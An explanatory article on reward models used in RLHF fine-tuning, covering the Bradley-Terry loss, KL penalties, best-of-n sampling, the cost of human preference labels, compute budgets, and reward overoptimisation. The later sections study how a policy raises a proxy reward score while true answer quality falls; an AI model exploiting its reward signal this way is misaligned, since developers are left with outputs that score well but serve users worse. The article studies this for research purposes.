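# Reward models in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: what they cost, how they fail, and how their quality affects the trained model

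## What is a reward model and how is it used to fine-tune a language model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer, usually a single number. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to fine-tune the chatbot's language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model has learned from human judgements. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

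Language models are fine-tuned, or trained further, because after pretraining they only continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and compared the two models' responses. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

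Some fine-tuning needs no reward model. If the task is arithmetic, a program can check the final number. But nobody can write a formula for a good summary or tactful advice. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher*, say RLHF exists because the traits developers want are hard to specify, whether through examples or a hand-written reward. Comparing answers is much easier, since most readers who see two summaries of the same article can say which they prefer. RLHF collects many such choices and fits a scoring function, the reward model, to them. This function is only an estimate, but training relies on it for every answer the language model writes.

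### The pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts to imitate good answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

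Next, labellers ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 preference comparisons, which record which of two answers the labeller judged better. These records are noisy, since two trained labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

The team then trained the reward model, starting from a supervised model. They replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, although the largest policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved computing power and training at the full size had proved unstable.

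In the last stage, the policy answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

Developers seldom run these stages just once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams using RLHF in production keep revising the preference data, the reward model and the evaluation prompts.

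### How comparisons become a score

The standard reward model rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

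Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts a 73% chance that the judge prefers A. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. If the judge preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the label is B, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the average loss over all comparisons. This pushes the two scores further apart when the model's ranking agrees with the label and pulls them together when it doesn't. The push is stronger when the label is surprising. In this example, the loss changes with the score difference at a rate of 0.73 if the label is B and 0.27 if it is A, so a wrong label on a pair the model ranked sensibly affects the scores more than a correct label would.

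The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also never compares answers to different prompts, so the data provide little evidence about whether an answer that scores 1.2 on one prompt is as good as an answer that scores 1.2 on another.

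Assuming that each answer has a single hidden strength is also a simplification. It rules out circular preferences and treats a lasting disagreement between two groups of people as random noise. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

Overfitting is the main practical problem in training a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass was enough to overfit, because each answer was used in up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. One pass over the data is still the usual practice, though Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that longer training can help.

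### Optimising the policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for a policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The average is over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over answers sampled from the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The penalty helps preserve what the model learned earlier and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

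The coefficient β sets the relative weight of the two terms. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the objective's exact solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, small differences in score have large effects. If one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

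Developers can't compute that ideal policy directly because there are too many possible answers, so they approach it with policy gradient algorithms such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO. In a typical step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with a baseline, such as the average score of the other answers, then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make answers above the baseline more probable and answers below it less probable. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, RLOO compares each score with the mean of the other three. The best answer is 1.33 above its baseline, the worst is 1.33 below, and the middle two equal theirs, so they don't contribute to the update. If all four scores were the same, the policy would learn nothing from the step, which is one reason the spread of a reward model's scores matters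 as well as their order.

In RLOO, as Lambert explains, every word of an answer receives the same credit, even words that had no bearing on the answer's score. PPO assigns credit more finely by training another network, the value model, which means keeping one more large model in memory.

### Best-of-n sampling

There is a simpler way to use a reward model, with no training of the policy at all: draw n answers to the prompt, score them, and keep the best. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. It amounts to a new policy, and the usual formula for its KL divergence from the original is

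KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation assigns each answer a number u, the share of the policy's answers that score below it. For a random answer, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers has density n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence of that density from the uniform one is log n − (n − 1)/n. The result depends only on the order of the scores. The divergence grows very slowly with n, from 1.8 nats at n = 16 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

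Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most pick the better answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2 (0.69 nats) from the original policy, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when each answer is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is generally the case for long free-form answers but often not for one-word answers.

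### Proxy reward and ground-truth reward

The training described so far maximises the reward model's score, which is an imperfect measure of the answer quality the developer wants. Researchers call this score the proxy reward and the desired quality the ground-truth reward. Preference data give only indirect evidence of the ground-truth reward. The two rewards tend to rise together at first, but with enough optimisation the ground-truth reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is known as overoptimisation.

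Studying that gap requires measuring the ground truth, which is very expensive with human judges. The effects are often small, so an accurate estimate of a preference rate takes many labels, and a curve requires such an estimate at many points in training. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem with a simulation that much later work has copied. They treated the score from the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the ground truth and called it the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and measured the gold score throughout training, which took only computing time.

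The method measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data, but not how far the gold model departs from human preferences. The simulated labels were also less noisy than human ones, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. And the gold model and its proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may well share errors that a human judge would notice. Results from such simulations probably show the general pattern of the problem more reliably than its size.

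A quicker check on a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, about 73%. Accuracies from different tests are not directly comparable. Malik and colleagues, for example, ask the reward model to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

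During training, the reward model scores on-policy data, meaning answers just generated by the current policy or a closely related model. Benchmarks mostly contain answers from other models, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on those answers can mislead.

### Learned reward models in 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning now also uses two sources of reward other than the single-number reward model. A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a test, such as whether the final answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its unit tests. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of an answer before giving its verdict.

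Most recent training recipes mix these sources. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one in unusual detail. The NVIDIA team trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in stages, starting with RLHF and then using verifiable rewards for instruction following, mathematics, coding and software engineering. The reward model had 72 billion parameters and was trained with the classic Bradley-Terry loss on 82,000 preference pairs. It was at least five times the size of the policy, whereas in 2022 the largest policy was much larger than its reward model. The team also dropped the KL penalty, and Lambert notes that doing so has become common in training for reasoning.

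The RLHF stage took about 800 steps. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 19 points on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, and by 9 points on a coding benchmark, although the RLHF prompts contained no coding problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the coding gain to shorter and less repetitive reasoning. The same stage lowered the model's score by 12 points on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions. The team kept mathematics out of RLHF because a reward model scores mathematical answers less reliably than a rule does, and including mathematics prompts in early runs had lowered a competition mathematics score by 2%. Rules can be incomplete, though. A checker that only counts words gives full marks to a bad summary of the right length. The team therefore added the reward model's score to the checker's result when training the 14-billion-parameter model,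 but only for answers that had passed the check.

The stages have no settled order. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) moves instruction following to the front, runs RLHF later with a generative reward model, and states that the best order depends on the model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) likewise puts verifiable rewards first and RLHF after them.

Some developers have moved away from reward models that output a single number. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference, for tasks no rule can check. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using single-number reward models for its new series. The policy itself now judges answers using written rubrics, and it improves at judging and answering together. Other developers train directly on the comparisons, with methods such as direct preference optimisation.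 Where every task has a checkable answer, the drawbacks of a reward model may outweigh its benefits. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives one reason for not using one, which is that its noise could overwhelm the training signal.

The older design is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe from September, uses a public reward model with 8 billion parameters to score answers in the RLHF stage that produces the released model, with a penalty for excessive length. The developers left instruction-following prompts out of that stage because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met complex constraints. Benchmark results from Malik and colleagues support this, with the same reward model picking the right answer 94% of the time on safety questions and 50% of the time on precise instructions.

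## Why is a good reward model expensive?

Most of the cost is human labour, and training the network is cheap by comparison. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model in 24 node-hours, equivalent to running one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 processors for a day. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, this costs less than $600. A small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook. The developer also has to pay to run the reward model throughout reinforcement learning and to test it, and the only decisive test is a complete fine-tuning run whose results people judge.

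### Buying human comparisons

Developers usually buy comparisons from a vendor such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages the labellers. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, the two sides first agree on long written instructions that cover many corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers comparisons in weekly batches for about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see its model improve by week four or five. The $500,000 is Lambert's estimate for a small contract of this kind. He gives it in *Lecture 8*, a talk from his course, drawing on his experience commissioning human data at Hugging Face. He doesn't say how many comparisons the money covers, so the price per comparison is unknown.

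Buyers expect to throw away much of the early batches because the labellers are still learning what the buyer wants, and the buyer is still discovering what the instructions left out. The HelpSteer3 guidelines include an example of what labellers have to learn. A user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the second gets the date and city right but names England. The guidelines require labellers to choose the first because the user asked about the winner, but a labeller who counts mistakes would choose the second.

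Labelling habits also differ between vendors. Scale AI's labellers mostly called one answer "better" than the other, while those at Translated, which handled the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, gave more hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train people differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, notes that the choice of vendor for written demonstrations could also markedly affect the trained model's performance.

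Some of the waste comes from developers and vendors rather than labellers. A team that can't train on each batch as it arrives can't tell the vendor what to fix in time, and it may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model. He adds that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Good labellers are scarce, so vendors can favour customers who are famous or have large budgets.

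Expertise raises the price further. Almost anyone can judge which of two stories is better, but judging between two bug fixes takes a programmer. For HelpSteer3, labellers of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, and labellers of code needed experience as software engineers. Scale AI sets pay partly by the skill required and partly by the local cost of living. Differences in the cost of living may help to explain why India and Egypt supplied 35% of the code labellers but less than 3% of those for general prompts. Wang and colleagues give no hourly rates. According to Lambert, buyers also have to book work on mathematics and code weeks ahead.

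### From judgements to usable comparisons

The rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers. Ranking reduces how much labellers have to read. A labeller who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairs from nine texts, instead of the 72 they would read if they judged each pair separately. But the pairs overlap heavily, so they carry less information than 36 separate comparisons. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons one at a time. Labellers wrote each prompt and then chose between two answers.

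HelpSteer3 is much smaller, at 40,476 comparisons, but each one took far more work. Three to five people judged each pair independently, giving at least 120,000 judgements from a pool of more than 6,400 labellers. The average task contained about 6,000 characters of conversation and answers, or roughly 1,000 words. The labeller rated both answers on five scales, justified each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words and explained the final choice in another 10 to 50. If each judgement took 20 minutes, which is only a guess, the dataset would have taken 40,000 hours, or about 20 years for one person working full-time.

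Developers pay for several judgements of the same pair because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and that a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. They also cite a study of summaries in which the researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time, so careless work can't be the whole explanation. Even so, they collected only one contractor's judgement for most of the InstructGPT comparisons because of cost.

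A rough calculation shows how much that saving reduced label accuracy. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 73% means p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, which gives p ≈ 0.84. A majority of three labellers is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.93. Using three labellers per pair instead of one would therefore have tripled the labelling bill and cut the share of wrong labels from 16% to 7%. The real gain would be smaller, because some pairs are hard for everyone and some disagreements are about taste.

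Filtering is the other way to get clean labels, and it costs money too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) gave each pair to three to five labellers, who marked their preference on a scale from −3 to 3. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. Dropping another 22%, the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878.

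Filtering left 7,118 of about 10,000 pairs, so the team paid for between four and seven judgements per usable pair. HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 comes from similar filtering. Both high figures were calculated after selecting judgements for agreement, so they are weak evidence of how often people agree before filtering. The filter also removes pairs whose responses are close in quality, which may be the most useful pairs for training a reward model once the policy has become good.

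### Why the bill comes back

A reward model learns to tell apart the answers that its labellers saw. For example, if an early policy often ignores part of the question, the reward model learns to penalise this. Training then mostly removes the fault, and the new answers differ in ways that the reward model had few examples of in its training data. *Llama 2* warns that the reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly when this happens. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons from its latest models before each new round of tuning. It collected them in weekly batches, 14 by Lambert's count, while it trained five successive versions of the chat model.

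New comparisons may also be harder to judge than old ones. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with labellers on 80.7% of pairs where they had rated one answer "significantly better", and on 54.7% of pairs where they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Labellers also agreed with each other more often when the answers clearly differed. If a better policy writes answers that are closer in quality, each comparison takes more care and yields a less reliable label.

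Lambert notes that human-written demonstrations don't need replacing in this way, because developers apply them directly to a base model. Scheduling makes the problem worse for comparisons, because a team that realises it should collect them a month later, from a better model, may find that the vendor has already assigned the labellers elsewhere.

Old data can still be useful, however. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its training mix and saw no harm from them. HelpSteer3 provides stronger evidence. Its answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, none of them from the Llama family, yet training a Llama policy with a reward model built on this data raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0. Fresh comparisons of the Llama policy's own answers might have worked better, but Wang and colleagues did not try them. The evidence supports refreshing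 the data as the policy changes, but it doesn't show that every comparison has to come from the policy in training.

### Memory and computing

Reinforcement learning takes far more compute than training the reward model. The main run in HelpSteer3 took 900 node-hours, about 37 times as many as training the reward model it used. All twelve single-number reward models in the paper, including those trained only for comparison, took 286 node-hours in total. An earlier attempt at the main run, with a higher learning rate, collapsed around step 140. At the usual two node-hours per step, that attempt used about as many node-hours as all twelve reward models together.

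Part of the expense is memory. PPO needs four models at once:

- the policy
- a frozen copy of the starting policy, for calculating the KL penalty
- the reward model
- the value model, which estimates how well an unfinished answer will score

RLOO and GRPO have no value model, so they need three. A developer who also drops the KL penalty needs only two.

Ouyang and colleagues started their value model from the reward model, so choosing a small reward model reduced the memory needed for both. In their largest run, these two models had 6 billion parameters each, and the other two models had 175 billion each. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of all four fill 724 gigabytes (GB). With reward and value models of 175 billion parameters each, the weights would have filled 1,400 GB.

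Many developers now do the opposite and pair a small policy with a large reward model. For example, a 72-billion-parameter reward model might score a 7-billion-parameter policy, which is close to the proportions NVIDIA used for the smaller Nemotron-Cascade model. A frozen model needs 2 bytes of memory per parameter for its weights. A model in training needs about 16 in a common set-up, because the optimiser also stores gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages. Reading or writing one token (a word fragment) takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. The totals below are for a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer.

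| Model | Memory | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in training (7 billion) | 112 GB | 56 trillion |
| Frozen starting policy (7 billion) | 14 GB | 14 trillion |
| Reward model (72 billion) | 144 GB | 144 trillion |
| **Total under RLOO or GRPO** | **270 GB** | **214 trillion** |
| Value model in training (7 billion), PPO only | 112 GB | 56 trillion |
| **Total under PPO** | **382 GB** | **270 trillion** |

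Under RLOO or GRPO, the 72-billion-parameter reward model accounts for more than half of the memory and two thirds of the operations, even though it only reads each answer once. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, the totals would fall to 140 GB and 84 trillion operations. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the larger reward model raises the minimum from two processors to four, without counting memory for intermediate results. If the value model were also started from the large reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did with their small one, training the value model alone would take 1,152 GB.

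The reward model's share of the running time is smaller than its share of the operations. It processes a whole answer in one pass, but the policy generates one token at a time, and for each token the processors must fetch all of the policy's weights from memory. Generating a batch of 500-token answers requires moving 14 GB of weights 500 times, or 7,000 GB in total, while scoring the batch requires moving the reward model's 144 GB of weights once.

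Most of the bill for the main HelpSteer3 run was probably for processors that were waiting, either for data from memory or for another stage of the training to finish. The run produced about 110,000 answers with a policy and a reward model of 70 billion parameters each. At 1,000 tokens per prompt and answer, this required roughly one petaflop/s-day of arithmetic, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The processors could have done about 300 petaflop/s-days in the time they were occupied. Longer answers would narrow that gap but not close it.

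In 2022, all this was still much less expensive than building the language model. The reinforcement learning stage of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640.

### Testing a reward model

A developer can measure a reward model's ranking accuracy in minutes, but the model's purpose is to train a good policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the trained policies directly. Because of the cost, they tested only nine reward models.

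The researchers had one policy with 8 billion parameters write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters (42 times as many as the policy), each scored all 128,000 answers. For each reward model, the researchers used its scores to build a set of preferred and rejected answers, then trained a separate copy of the policy on that set. They put the nine trained policies and a few untrained ones on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

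Even this test was a cheaper version, because it used direct preference optimisation, which needs the reward model's scores only once, instead of a policy gradient method such as PPO, which keeps generating new answers and scoring them. The experiment therefore provides weaker evidence about reward models whose errors emerge only during a long run. Nine runs like the largest one for HelpSteer3 would take 8,100 node-hours, or nearly $200,000 at $3 per processor-hour, although a policy with 8 billion parameters would need much less.

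Collecting enough votes is also expensive, because the differences between policies are often small. It takes about 2,500 votes to distinguish a true win rate of 52% from 50% with a margin of two standard errors. Each policy in the experiment took part in about 2,000 comparisons, enough to estimate its rating to within roughly 10 points either way. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a lead of 10 points corresponds to winning 51.4% of the time. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many votes.

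Volunteers cast these votes for free, but companies now pay for the same service. Lambert cites an announcement by Arena, which runs the website, that its annualised revenue had reached about $100 million within eight months of launching paid testing. This self-reported figure is better evidence of the demand for human evaluation than of its price.

Most teams therefore choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, then run the full test once, on that model. Frick and colleagues argue that slow feedback limits how good reward models can become, because nobody can try many versions.

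### Ways to cut the bill

The most obvious way to save money is to have a language model do the labelling. Labels can cost almost nothing, but only when the developer knows in advance which answer should be better. For example, to teach a model to obey precise instructions, a developer can ask for a poem in which every sentence starts with G, ask again without that condition, and mark the first answer as better. For general quality, the labels are only as good as the model that judges the answers. Wang and colleagues list three drawbacks of using GPT-4: it is less accurate than the best reward models trained on human labels, it is biased towards answers that resemble its own, and OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of the results. They also point out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having the strongest language models.

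A compromise is to let a language model label everything and pay people to correct it where it is probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a method for finding those places:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on the labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. Where it strongly agrees with GPT-4o's label, the label is probably right. Where it gives the supposedly worse answer a much higher score, the label is probably wrong, and the method reverses it.
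3. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the GPT-4o labels that look safe. It leaves out many of the uncertain ones.
5. The process repeats for several rounds on a quarter of the data. The last reward model then labels the whole dataset.

The method was tested on two public datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). GPT-4o labeled 74.7% of the pairs correctly in HH-RLHF and 78.8% in TL;DR. With human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7% of the TL;DR pairs, the reward models reached 89.6% and 88.0% accuracy. Small policies were then trained on each set of labels, and another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared their answers with the starting policy's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained policy won.

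| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human, as published | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| All human, after correction | 55.7 | 60.2 |

On these figures, RLTHF does better than full human labelling with about a fifteenth of the human effort. But the experiment used no new human labels, only corrected versions of the labels in the existing datasets. To make the corrections, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the corrected labels as the truth when measuring accuracy, and also used them as the human labels in RLTHF.

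The corrected labels produced better policies, so correcting them was a reasonable way to remove noise. But the correction also meant that the 6% to 7% of labels RLTHF used had already benefited from all the others. A team starting from nothing would have uncorrected human labels on the pairs that people are most likely to mislabel. Those pairs would also take longer to judge, so 6% of the labels would probably cost more than 6% of the money. RLTHF's lead over full human labelling is only about two points on 4,000 test prompts, which is close to what chance could produce. On HH-RLHF, the method clearly beats having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs, but how much it would save in a real project is unknown.

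On both datasets in the table, the human labels as published produced policies less than two points better than GPT-4o's labels did. Where the human data is noisy, replacing it with AI labels may reduce policy quality very little.

Developers can also reuse public datasets such as Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, which combine selected older datasets and so need little or no new labelling. When Wang and colleagues trained the same network on each dataset, its accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench was 73.6% with Skywork-Preference, 76.3% with INF-ORM-Preference and 79.9% with the English part of HelpSteer3. Training took 64 node-hours on each of the first two and 24 on the HelpSteer3 data, though at these prices the extra computing hardly matters. Whether the lower accuracy matters depends on how much worse it makes the policy.

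The cheapest option is to download a finished reward model, which removes the cost of both labelling and training. HelpSteer3 also trained a policy with NVIDIA's older public reward model, which raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 80.7. The new reward model raised it to 87.0, so the old one delivered about three quarters of the gain without any new comparisons. The conditions were favourable, since NVIDIA had built both reward models on closely related Llama networks. A team whose policy comes from a different family has less reason to expect such a result, and it still has to pay for the memory to run the reward model and for testing the finished policy.

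## What happens to real quality as the policy is optimised harder?

Human judgements showed overoptimisation, where answers get worse while their scores keep rising, as early as 2020. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty, so some moved much further from the starting policy than others. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

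Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy has become better at earning the reward model's score, but a higher score no longer means a better answer.

### The simulated experiment of 2022

Two years later, Gao and colleagues looked for a formula to describe the whole curve. In their simulation, they used InstructGPT's reward model as the "gold" measure of quality and smaller reward models as the proxies.

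The policy in most runs had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on human-written demonstrations. The team optimised it against each proxy by PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, by best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

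With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. The team published the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the number of samples grew, and the table shows some of them.

| Samples | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
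|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as the sample grows, because the earlier answers are still available to pick. The gold score fluctuates on a single question, and its curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

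### The two fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The average gold score fitted one formula for best-of-n sampling,

gain = d(a − b·d),

and another for reinforcement learning,

gain = d(a − b·log d).

The team fitted the coefficients a and b to the data. Both are positive, and their values differ between methods and proxies. Broadly, a describes how much optimisation improves real quality, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

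The square root has a simple explanation, which Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, work out. Suppose that optimisation multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(t × score) and then rescales, as the ideal policy under a KL penalty does. When t is small, average quality changes in proportion to t, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to t². Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the KL divergence. To a first approximation,

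gain = ρσ√(2·KL),

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy's scores and true quality, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality. With a perfect proxy, ρ is 1 and the gain is σ√(2·KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that no policy can gain more than this at a given KL divergence if the quality of the possible answers is normally distributed.

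The next term in Choi and colleagues' approximation is proportional to the KL divergence. When that term is negative, the result has the same form as the best-of-n formula, which gives some reason to think that the formula is more than a convenient fit. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit, so the formula implies an infinitely steep improvement at the start of training. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that it probably fails there, but kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse, as with log(1 + d) in place of log d, or needed an extra coefficient.

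### Where the peaks lie

The formulas give the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. For best-of-n, the slope of the gain with respect to d is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at

d = a/(2b),

where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which reaches zero at

log d = a/b − 1,

where the gain is b·d.

The example below uses invented coefficients to show how the curves behave. The coefficient a is 1 for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, while b is 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

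| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20.1 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Gain at half that KL divergence | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| Gain at twice that KL divergence | 1.04 | 1.66 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

By the usual formula for best-of-n, 6.25 nats corresponds to about 1,400 samples. The peak is broad, so stopping early loses little of the gain. In this example, 16 samples give a gain of 0.99 and 100 samples give 1.18. Losing the whole gain would take almost 200 billion samples. A worse proxy makes over-optimisation much easier. If b were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the gain would peak at about six samples and disappear at about 150.

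Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the prediction. For reinforcement learning, they fitted their formula to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest. This is a weaker test, because they had already seen data from that range when they chose the formula.

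A developer can't simply use these formulas to decide when to stop optimising, because fitting a and b requires measurements of true quality, which the developer lacks. The proxy score is easy to measure, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for it.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared

In the 2022 experiment, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement or do the same damage. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting policy generates, so its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step changes the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

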